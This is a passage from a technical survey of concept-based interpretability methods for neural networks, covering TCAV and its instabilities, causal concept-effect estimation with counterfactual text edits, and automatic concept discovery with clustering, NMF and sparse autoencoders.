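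**Distractors.** Even when the classifier is accurate, the CAV can point in a different direction from the one in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose a layer has two units, and stripes raise only the first, while brighter lighting raises both equally. Subtracting the second unit from the first detects stripes best because it cancels out the lighting, so the CAV points along (1, −1). If a class's score rises with the second unit and doesn't depend on the first, adding stripes would not affect it. But its sensitivity along the CAV is negative for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0.

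*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a pattern-based CAV. For a concept that is present or absent, this is the average activation of the pictures with the concept minus the average activation of those without it. In the lighting example it points along (1, 0), so the sensitivity is correctly zero.

Pahde and colleagues compared pattern-based and ordinary CAVs on computer-drawn birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as the beak, with all other parts varying at random. An accurate network must use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With pattern-based CAVs, the score differed from 0.5 by the maximum possible amount, 0.5, in all three networks tested, but with ordinary CAVs it did so in only one. However, ordinary CAVs were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it, and the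 researchers recommend them for detecting a concept rather than measuring its effect.

*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) makes a concept vector from words instead of example pictures. It uses a linear map from a network's activations to the space that CLIP uses for both images and text. CLIP's text encoder turns a description of the concept into a vector in that space, where an analyst can compare it with the mapped activations of any picture. However, an error in the map or in how CLIP encodes the description can be mistaken for a property of the network.

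### Why the score changes between runs

The worked example shows how a new set of random pictures can change a score. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) proved that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures and the concept pictures stay fixed. The variance of each picture's sensitivity falls at the same rate, because the sensitivity is the CAV multiplied by a fixed gradient.

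The TCAV score may not stabilize as the analyst adds random pictures, because it depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose picture D has a true sensitivity of 0.06 and the random pictures add an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its computed sign will be wrong in about 27% of runs. With 100 times as many random pictures, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the sign is almost never wrong. But if a picture's true sensitivity is exactly zero, its computed sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many random pictures the analyst uses. All the pictures in a run share one CAV, so the signs of several borderline pictures can flip together, and adding more pictures of the class does not average out these errors.

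Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as 1/N throughout, while the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant in most settings. To estimate the vector itself, they recommend using as many random pictures as possible and computing the difference between the two averages, as in a pattern-based CAV. To estimate the score, they recommend splitting the random pictures among many runs and averaging the results, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

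Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object to splitting the examples among several runs. Suppose a picture's true sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero when one run uses all the examples. The estimated sensitivity will then be positive about 98% of the time. Dividing the examples among four runs makes each CAV twice as noisy, and the estimate is positive only 84% of the time. Averaging the runs makes the score steadier, but the extra noise in each CAV pulls it towards 0.5, so concepts look weaker than they are.

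Their alternative uses all the examples for one CAV and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1. A picture's vote is Φ(κ·S/τ), where S is the picture's sensitivity, τ is the standard deviation of S, κ is a constant, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The analyst estimates τ from how much the CAV would vary with different examples. The score is the average vote.

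- With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior information.
- With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as an average over s separate runs, and its variance is no larger under their model.
- As κ grows without limit, the votes become 0 or 1 and the result is the ordinary TCAV score.

Suppose τ is 0.1 for every picture in the worked example and κ is 1. When the CAV turns, picture D's vote falls from 0.73 to 0.46, instead of from 1 to 0, and the score falls from 0.74 to 0.73. The score changes so little partly by chance, because picture B's vote rises by almost as much as D's falls.

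In tests on CUB with ten attributes and ten species, ordinary TCAV was the most variable method. The version matched to five separate runs had the lowest variance, and smoothing hardly changed how concepts ranked. But smoothing cannot correct a CAV that points the wrong way. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so a CAV trained on all the photographs partly captures which species have it. When Schnoor and colleagues compared the scores with a reference that gave each species equal weight, the error of some smoothed versions grew slightly with more examples, because the extra data made the CAV a more precise estimate of a direction that partly reflected species.

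### Layers, entangled concepts and position

A stable score can still be misleading. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues examined three reasons why, using ordinary photographs and Elements, a set of computer-drawn pictures in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object.

The first reason is that **the score depends on the layer**. In a network trained on Elements, the CAV for "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. To measure such conflicts, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers whose TCAV score was above that of CAVs trained on random pictures, then converted the count into a consistency score that is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was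 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for selected classes and concepts in a network trained on ImageNet. Outright conflict was rare, but 23% of the Elements scores and 14% of the ImageNet ones were 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

*E-TCAV* (2026) also reports disagreement between layers, and proposes a faster approximation that uses the penultimate layer as a proxy. In most classifiers the class score is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations, so its gradient with respect to them is the same for every picture. All the pictures then have the same sensitivity to the concept, and a single run of TCAV can only give 0 or 1.

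**Concepts can also be entangled**, so that a CAV for one carries information about another. In one version of Elements, every red object was a triangle, although triangles could have other colours. "Red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant, because its CAV had become similar to the one for "triangle". The network had classified all 2,374 test pictures of striped triangles correctly, so it was unlikely to be relying on red. The significance test does not detect this problem, since the overlap is present in every run, but comparing the CAVs with each other does. The cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with the association between the two concepts, and similarity was often negative for concepts that exclude each other, such as red and blue.

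**Position** matters because a layer of an image network usually keeps a separate group of units for each part of the picture. A CAV covers all of them, so if the striped examples all have their stripes on the left, the CAV represents "stripes on the left". Analysts can check for this by measuring the length of the CAV's entries for each part of the picture and mapping the results. They can also make CAVs for specific positions on purpose. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random ones, which showed that the network responded to where the stripes were.

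Nicolson and colleagues then tried these checks on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. With random pictures as negative examples, the classifiers for medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" were right only 50% to 65% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Using pictures that lacked the feature as negatives raised accuracy to 60% to 75%, but "regular vascular structures" then resembled its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", more than any other concept, probably because the two used the same negative pictures.

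The resulting TCAV scores still looked convincing, as many agreed across layers and the irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores, so agreement with expert opinion is weak evidence that a CAV is sound. Scores were unclear even for a ruler in the picture, which is easy to detect. The ruler's score was above the random level in one layer and below it in another, though the accuracy of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point.

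### Deliberately altered pictures

Someone who controls the concept pictures can alter an explanation without changing the network. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes small changes to these pictures that significantly shift TCAV results, though the effect depends on the class, concept and layer. Adding random noise to the pictures also changed the results, so this weakness matters even without an attack.

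*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) addresses a related problem, in which an attacker alters the pictures that the network classifies. When pictures from 20 ImageNet classes were altered until the network misclassified them, the activations stayed closer to the concept with the paper's modified CAVs than with ordinary ones. That result does not cover tampering with the concept pictures, so an auditor who gets those pictures from the company whose network is being audited would do better to collect a second set independently.

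### Decodable is not the same as used

A concept is decodable if a classifier can read it from a layer's activations, and used if the network's output depends on it. The accuracy of the classifier in step 3 measures only whether the concept is decodable. Crabbé and van der Schaar used classifiers to read patients' cancer grades, with 90% to 100% accuracy, from the activations of a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. The grade was not an input, and they concluded that the network had discovered the grading system. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that the network did receive, so the grade may be easy to recover from the activations whether or not the network uses it.

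Sensitivity comes closer than classifier accuracy to measuring whether a network uses a concept, because it depends on the gradient of the output. If the class score does not change along the CAV, the sensitivity is zero however accurate the classifier is. Schnoor and colleagues therefore use accuracy to test whether a network encodes a concept, and sensitivity to test whether it uses the concept. But sensitivity can be misleading if the CAV is poor. Red had a high score on Elements although the network apparently did not use it, and Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) found in *ICON decomposition* that CAVs gave importance to an image artefact that was absent from a network's training data.

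Even an accurate CAV gives only limited evidence that the network uses the concept. The gradient describes a very small step from the current activation, and a larger step may have a different effect or lead to activations that no real picture produces. The TCAV score also counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept that raises every picture's class score by a negligible amount still gets a score of 1. Changing the concept in the input and recording how the prediction changes gives stronger evidence.

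### A checklist for analysts

| Possible failure | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The layer does not encode the concept, or not along one direction | Test the classifier on new pictures, then try a curved boundary | Accuracy near 50%, or much higher with the curved boundary |
| The CAV represents something else as well | Compare it with CAVs for related concepts, and sort new pictures by how well they match it | Opposites look alike, or the top pictures share another feature |
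| Distractors have tilted the CAV | Recompute it as the difference between average activations | The score changes markedly |
| The result comes from the random pictures | Repeat with new random sets and compare with CAVs trained on random pictures only | The scores overlap with the random ones |
| Borderline pictures decide the score | Plot the sensitivities, or use the smooth score | Many values close to zero |
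| The result depends on the layer | Repeat at several layers | Layers fall on opposite sides of the random level |
| The CAV is tied to one position | Map the CAV's size across the picture | Most of its weight lies in one area |
| The concept pictures are unrepresentative or altered | Use a second, independent set, and add slight noise | The score changes markedly |
| The network encodes the concept but does not use it | Change the concept in the input | The prediction stays the same |

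## Measuring how much a concept changes a prediction

Changing a concept in the input shows whether a network uses it, but such changes are hard to make, so analysts often compare existing inputs. They take the average prediction for inputs that have the concept and subtract the average for inputs that lack it. This difference measures association, which can differ greatly from the concept's effect on the prediction when concepts tend to occur together.

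Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews and outputs a satisfaction score. The score starts at 0.2, and the model adds 0.2 if the review praises the food and 0.5 if it praises the service. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so 80% of reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 20% of reviews that say the food is bad.

| Reviews | Share praising the service | Average score |
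|---|---|---|
| Good food | 80% | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Bad food | 20% | 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

Good-food reviews score 0.5 higher on average than bad-food reviews, but changing only a review's opinion of the food moves the score by 0.2. The other 0.3 is there because good-food reviews also praise the service more often. The association can have the wrong sign. If 20% of good-food reviews and 80% of bad-food reviews praised the service, good-food reviews would average 0.5 and bad-food reviews 0.6, so good food would appear to lower the score.

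Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect as the average change in a model's output when only that concept changes in the input:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(X) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(X) is the model's output, E is an average, and do(C = 1) means making the concept present in an input, rather than selecting inputs that already have it. Without the "do", the formula gives the misleading gap of 0.5. The altered input is called a counterfactual, in this case the same review as it would have read if the food had been bad. This method changes the input, whereas an intervention in a CBM replaces a predicted concept inside the model.

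To apply the definition, an analyst has to assume a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which. Suppose diners who enjoy their meal become more generous about the waiter, and this alone explains why good-food reviews praise the service more often. Improving the food would then also change what the review says about the service, and the total effect of food would be 0.5. The direct effect, with the service held fixed, would still be 0.2. The reviews look the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which account is right.

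### Editing images

Goyal and colleagues first tested whether existing methods report an effect when a concept is merely associated with the prediction. They drew pictures that each contained one bar and trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The concept was the bar's colour, which they could change to measure its exact effect. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The network ignored colour, so the effect was zero, but the gap in average output between red bars and the rest was 0.21, and the TCAV score was 0.76, well above the neutral 0.5. When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the network did use colour. The effect was 0.58, while the gap and the TCAV score were both 1.00.

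Photographs are harder to edit than drawn bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a conditional variational autoencoder. This network compresses a picture into a short code and learns to rebuild the picture from the code, the class label and the concept label. Rebuilding from the same code with and without the concept should give two pictures that differ only in the concept. With random codes, the estimated effect for the heavily skewed bars was 0.59, close to the true 0.58. For photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted in, the estimate was 0.65 and the true effect 0.69. Codes computed from real pictures gave only about half the true effect in both cases.

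The method assumes that the generator has learned to separate the concept from whatever usually appears with it. But the generator learns from the same skewed data as the classifier, so it may add a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks, which they ran on pictures of coloured digits. The digit's own label, treated as a concept, should have a large effect, and they measured 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. A label assigned at random should have no effect, and they measured 0.003. They warn that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

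### Making a model forget

In 2020, software could not reliably rewrite a text so that only one concept changed. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) changed the model's representation of the text instead. Its example is a classifier that predicts the sentiment of political commentary. The prediction might depend on the adjectives or on which politician the article discusses, and the two are correlated because writers choose harsher adjectives for politicians they dislike.

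To measure the effect of adjectives, Feder and colleagues take BERT, a language model that turns text into activations for use in other tasks, and train a second copy with this loss:

L = L_language + L_politician − λ · L_adjectives

The first term preserves BERT's general language ability, and the second makes the copy retain information about the politician. The minus sign on the third term trains the copy to make adjectives undetectable, and λ sets how strongly. The researchers then build one classifier on the original and one on the copy, and compare their outputs on the same texts. If the class probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) with the original and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) with the copy, the effect is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6.

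This method needs no edited texts, but it assumes that the researcher's causal graph identifies the right concepts to retain and that the copy has lost only the intended one. Without the second term, the copy might lose the politician along with the adjectives, and the measured effect of the adjectives would include the effect of the politician. The method also measures only the effect of removing a concept, not of changing it, such as from bad food to good food. Because it compares two separately trained classifiers, some of the difference may come from the extra training.

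### CEBaB: reviews edited by people

To find out which methods estimate effects accurately, researchers needed texts with trustworthy counterfactuals. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant website. Each rewrite changed one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, and workers tried to leave everything else alone. The resulting dataset has 15,089 texts. In the paper's example, a four-star review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter. Making the waiter friendly raises the rating to five stars, and making the lobster terrible instead lowers it to two.

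Five workers then labelled the four aspects in every text, and five gave each text a star rating. For 99% of the edited aspects, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

We can use these pairs to measure a concept's effect on a classifier by subtracting the classifier's output on one text from its output on the other. Changing the sentiment about food from negative to positive raised a BERT classifier's rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in people's ratings. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98, so the classifier gave service more weight than people did.

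Abraham and colleagues asked each explanation method to predict the effect of an edit without seeing the edited text. They scored the prediction by its distance from the measured effect, using three distances. One compares only the direction of the two effects, another only their size, and the third both. They tested six methods:

- ConExp, the plain gap between averages
- TCAV, adapted to give a result for each review
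- ConceptSHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the concepts
- INLP, which deletes from the activations the directions that linear classifiers use to detect the concept
- CausaLM
- S-Learner, a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the aspect labels

The crude baseline picked another real review whose predicted aspects matched those the edited text should have, and took the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original review and this one. None of the six methods beat this baseline overall, and only INLP and S-Learner equalled it on any of the distances. The comparison was not quite even, since the baseline and S-Learner were given the change to predict and predicted labels for all four aspects, while TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM were given neither. Still, it should not be hard for methods that use a classifier's internals to beat one that ignores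 them.

### Language models as editors

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write the edits. The prompt told it to change one aspect of a CEBaB review and keep the confounders fixed, which are the concepts that influence both the changed concept and the text. Mediators, which the changed concept influences, must be free to change if the analyst wants the total effect.

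They also developed an alternative called matching, which searches a pool of existing reviews for the one most like the original except for the changed concept. Their version learns its similarity measure from edits ChatGPT wrote beforehand, and runs up to 1,000 times faster than writing a new edit for each review.

On CEBaB, with errors averaged over five classifiers and the three distances, ChatGPT's edits had an error of 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. A small model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The error was 0.52 for the best matching method, 0.58 for CEBaB's baseline and 0.66 for a randomly chosen review. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool, their matching method's error fell to 0.09, so matching was limited mainly by the lack of a close enough review.

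Many explanation methods give importance scores that are not in the units of the model's output. Gat and colleagues proposed a test that also works for these scores, called order-faithfulness. An explanation passes if it ranks one concept above another only when the first has the larger effect on the model's predictions. Someone auditing a hiring model, for instance, needs to know whether gender affects its predictions more than experience does. Gat and colleagues proved that explanations based on counterfactuals always pass, while for any method that uses only observed data, a hidden confounder can reverse the true order without changing the explanation. The proof assumes that the average prediction for the approximate counterfactuals equals that for real ones, which is uncertain when a language model writes them.

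### Counterfactuals from a known causal model

Human edits are guesses about what a reviewer would have written. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) instead provides a benchmark of texts generated by a known process. A structural causal model, which is a set of equations, computes each concept's value from the concepts that influence it plus random noise. GPT-4o then turns these values into a text, guided by a template and an invented persona. The three datasets contain interviews with nurses at risk of workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants.

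Each counterfactual keeps the noise, template and persona, changes one concept, and recomputes every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again with its randomness switched off. In one interview, changing the nurse from male to female also changes the nurse's department from psychiatry to intensive care, because department depends on gender in the equations. The reference is therefore the concept's total effect, including its effect through other concepts.

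They used the benchmark to explain five models, from small classifiers to GPT-4o. The error is again an average of CEBaB's three distances. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons in which the explanation puts two changes in the right order, and random guesses would be right about half the time.

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
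| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values, as in CEBaB's baseline | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general similarity of meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with a language model not tuned to the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the activations (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Edits by a language model ordered the effects no better than chance, although they were the best approach on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues think these edits did well on CEBaB because people and language models edit short reviews similarly. In *LIBERTy*, the reference follows equations that the editing model is not given, while the pool for matching comes from those same equations. A side test on the job applications supports this explanation. Telling the editing model to keep all other concepts fixed gave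 a lower error (0.54) than letting it adjust the mediators itself (0.57), even though mediators change in the reference. The editor was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

The winning method also had an advantage on one of the five explained models, a DeBERTa language model fine-tuned to predict the label. The method measures similarity with a DeBERTa that the researchers fine-tuned for the same task. Its error was 0.16 for that model but 0.48 for GPT-4o, where matching on concept probabilities had an error of 0.52. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which kind of matching to use when explaining a large language model.

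Two approaches outside this ranking build causal effects into training. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes training a second model to imitate the original model's behaviour on real texts and approximate counterfactuals. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Shah (2026) trains explanations with mediation analysis, a technique from medicine and economics for estimating how much of an effect passes through each intermediate step. The training pushes the effects of irrelevant concepts towards zero and requires the relevant ones to account for the whole output.

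### When an edit changes more than the concept

The main objection to all these methods is that an edit meant to change one concept usually changes other things too. To catch this, Gat and colleagues used classifiers to discard ChatGPT's edits if another listed concept had changed. Toker and colleagues had 13 people judge whether both texts in each pair could be the same person's in a parallel world, and the average rating was 4.44 out of 5. But classifiers can check only the concepts on the list, and readers may miss small differences that affect a model.

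Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found such a difference in *RATE*, where they used GPT-4o to edit texts for reward models, which score a language model's answers to approximate human preferences. GPT-4o corrected typos regardless of what it was asked to change. One film review full of typos began with a vowel and scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, so beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by 2 points.

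Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restored the initial vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites are free of typos, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. When Reber and colleagues added more and more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, a single rewrite made the vowel look increasingly harmful, while the double rewrite kept giving an effect near zero. The errors cancel only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change when adding the concept as when removing it, and if those changes affect the score independently of the concept. If a rewriter lengthens every text it makes more positive and shortens every text it makes more negative, the comparison still includes the effect of length.

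Another problem with removing a concept is that the model may infer it from what remains. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) notes that a language model may guess a patient's race from their name after the race is removed from the text. Replacing one race with another is safer because the model can then use the stated value.

Even an edit that changes only the intended concept can give a misleading estimate of its effect if the model reacts to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer in 14.1%. They recommend comparing every edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the text, because paraphrasing more of the text changes more answers.

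With this comparison, they re-examined an earlier study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for exaggerated, emotional language and all in the smaller of two models. This does not prove that gender has no effect, since there were only 100 patient descriptions and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning. But the comparison can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. In a test on professional biographies, changing the person from male to female lowered a model's score for "professor" relative to "nurse" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer, because the score typically varies by 15 to 20 between biographies, but the shift was far too consistent to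 be chance.

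## Finding concepts in a trained network without naming them first

TCAV and the causal methods can measure only the concepts that somebody thought to test. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball when Inception V3 recognised basketball, probably because 48 of the 50 training images they inspected showed a jersey. Someone choosing which concepts to test would probably have included the ball and might never have thought of jerseys.

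Some methods need no list of concepts. They look for patterns that recur in a layer's activations and measure how much each pattern affects the output. A person or a language model names the patterns afterwards.

### One equation for several methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods all solve a version of one problem, dictionary learning. Each approximates an activation a as a weighted sum of k fixed vectors:

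a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

The vectors d₁ to dₖ form the dictionary, and each is a candidate concept. The coefficient z₁ measures how strongly the first concept is present in one input. For many inputs, the equation becomes A ≈ ZD, and each method chooses Z and D to minimize the squared error ‖A − ZD‖². The methods differ in the constraints they place on Z and D.

| Method | Coefficients (Z) | Dictionary (D) |
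|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering, used in ACE | One coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0 | Each entry is the average of a cluster |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Any values, including negative ones | Entries are at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), used in CRAFT | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A trained encoder computes them, and only a few are above zero | Usually far more entries than the layer has units |

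Suppose a layer has two units, and the dictionary contains (2, 1) for stripes and (0, 2) for a beak. A picture of a striped bird's head has the activation (4, 4), which equals 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (0, 2). NMF and SAEs can describe it as stripes plus a beak. Clustering assigns it only to the nearest entry, which is stripes, so the description omits the beak.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared PCA, clustering and NMF on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. PCA rebuilt the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering. But its dictionary changed most between different subsets of the images. On a measure where lower is more stable, PCA scored 0.38, NMF 0.14 and clustering 0.08. They recommend NMF as a compromise.

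### Clustering pieces of images

The method of Ghorbani and colleagues, called ACE, explains one class at a time:

1. Take 50 images of the class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
2. Resize each segment to the network's input size and record its activation at a late layer.
3. Group the activations into 25 clusters and keep the 40 segments nearest the centre of each. Drop clusters whose segments come from only a few images.
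4. Compute a TCAV score for each cluster, with its segments as the concept pictures.

In a test of whether the clusters made sense to people, 30 participants saw sets of six segments, one of which came from a different concept. They found the odd one out 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand.

They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. The concepts therefore affect the output, and for those classes their arrangement matters little.

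ACE sometimes splits what a person would call one concept into several. It identified wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently. Segments on a plain grey background are also unlike the photographs the network learned from, which may distort their activations.

### Factorising activations

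*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) avoids the grey background by using rectangular crops, since modern classifiers are often trained on cropped images. It selects the images that the network assigned to a class, including those assigned wrongly, and applies NMF to the activations of their crops. If a concept is hard to understand, it takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and applies NMF to their activations at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

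To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation and runs the rest of the network. After many repetitions, it computes the total Sobol index of each concept:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | M₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Y is the class score, and M₋ᵢ is the set of all random multipliers except the one for concept i. The index is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when the other multipliers are fixed. If the score were 3M₁ + M₂, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike a TCAV score, the index reflects the size of an effect and covers large changes as well as tiny ones.

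In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when they clear snow.

Importance scores for single images can also show how a network misclassifies images. Fel, Boutin and colleagues found that peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of lemon images, and that the network labelled an orange "lemon" because of its peel. When the main concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

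To see whether CRAFT helps people, its developers showed participants a network's decisions with explanations and then asked them to predict its decisions on new images. A score of 1 means participants predicted the decisions as well as people who saw no explanations.

| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased network | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Kinds of leaf | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
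| Red fox or kit fox | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT helped a great deal on the first task, but it did only slightly better than heatmaps on the leaf task, and no method helped on the fox task. Discovered concepts seem most useful when the network relies on something simple that people can see once someone points it out.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers apply SAEs mainly to language models, where single units often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. An SAE therefore has many more dictionary entries than the layer has units. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used 73,728 entries for a layer of 2,304 units in the small language model Gemma-2-2B (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

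An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into coefficients z, and the decoder, whose weights are the dictionary, turns z into a reconstruction x̂. The original training loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is the sum of the coefficients' sizes, and a larger λ leaves fewer coefficients above zero. Newer versions often keep only the largest coefficients instead of using the second term.

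ACE and CRAFT usually study one class, but a single SAE can cover everything a layer represents. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations accurately with few entries, so an entry may have little to do with the model's answer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which argues for models that are interpretable by design. An analyst can check whether an entry affects the answer by changing its coefficient and running the rest of the model.

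### Whether the concepts are enough

Each concept in a list can matter while the list as a whole misses much of what the network uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore defined a completeness score for a set of concepts:

η = (P[h(g(v(x))) gives y] − r) / (P[f(x) gives y] − r)

Here f is the network, y is the correct label and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The list v(x) contains the concept scores, which measure how closely each part of the input's activation matches each concept. The function g turns these scores back into an activation, and h is the rest of the network, left unchanged. The analyst trains g to make the first accuracy as high as possible. The score is 1 if the concepts alone are enough to reach the network's full accuracy, and 0 if they do no better than guessing.

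Their example shows why testing concepts one at a time is not enough. Suppose several concepts are each present or absent at random, and the network outputs "yes" when an odd number are present. Someone who knows all but one of them can do no better than guess, so the completeness score of that incomplete set is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues adapted the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The ConceptSHAP value of concept cᵢ, from a set C of m concepts, is

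sᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ C∖{cᵢ} of [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)]

This is the average increase in completeness from adding cᵢ to the concepts already present, taken over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose stripes alone have a completeness of 0.5, a mane alone 0.3, and both together 0.9. Stripes add 0.5 if they come first and 0.6 if they come second, so their value is 0.55. The mane's value is 0.35, and the two values add up to 0.9.

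On film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. The network was 90% accurate and guessing would give 50%, so the concept scores alone give an accuracy of about 89%. The four published ConceptSHAP values should add up to the completeness of 0.97 but total 0.90, so at least one of these figures must be approximate.

High completeness means that the concept scores carry enough information to predict the label. People may still be unable to understand the concepts, and the reconstruction could match the network's accuracy while making different mistakes. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes that learning g can also take a long time.

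### Giving a direction a name

Researchers usually name a discovered concept by looking at the inputs where it is strongest. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. People therefore agree fairly well on a name, but their agreement does not show that the network detects what the name describes.

SAEs have too many entries for people to name by hand, so researchers often have language models do it. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate an entry and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model then receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the entry, and predicts which ones do. The score is its accuracy, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

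This test can be too easy. The passages that do not activate the entry are chosen at random, so if an entry responds only to praise in film reviews, the description "film reviews" could still score well. The test also checks only when the entry is active, not how the entry affects the output.

Yeh and colleagues tested the effect on the output more directly. For each concept in the film reviews, they added five matching phrases to the end of every test review. The average score, where higher means more positive, was originally 0.52. It fell to 0.10 with phrases from a concept that expressed harsh criticism, such as "poorly constructed", and rose to 0.68 with phrases from one that expressed strong praise.

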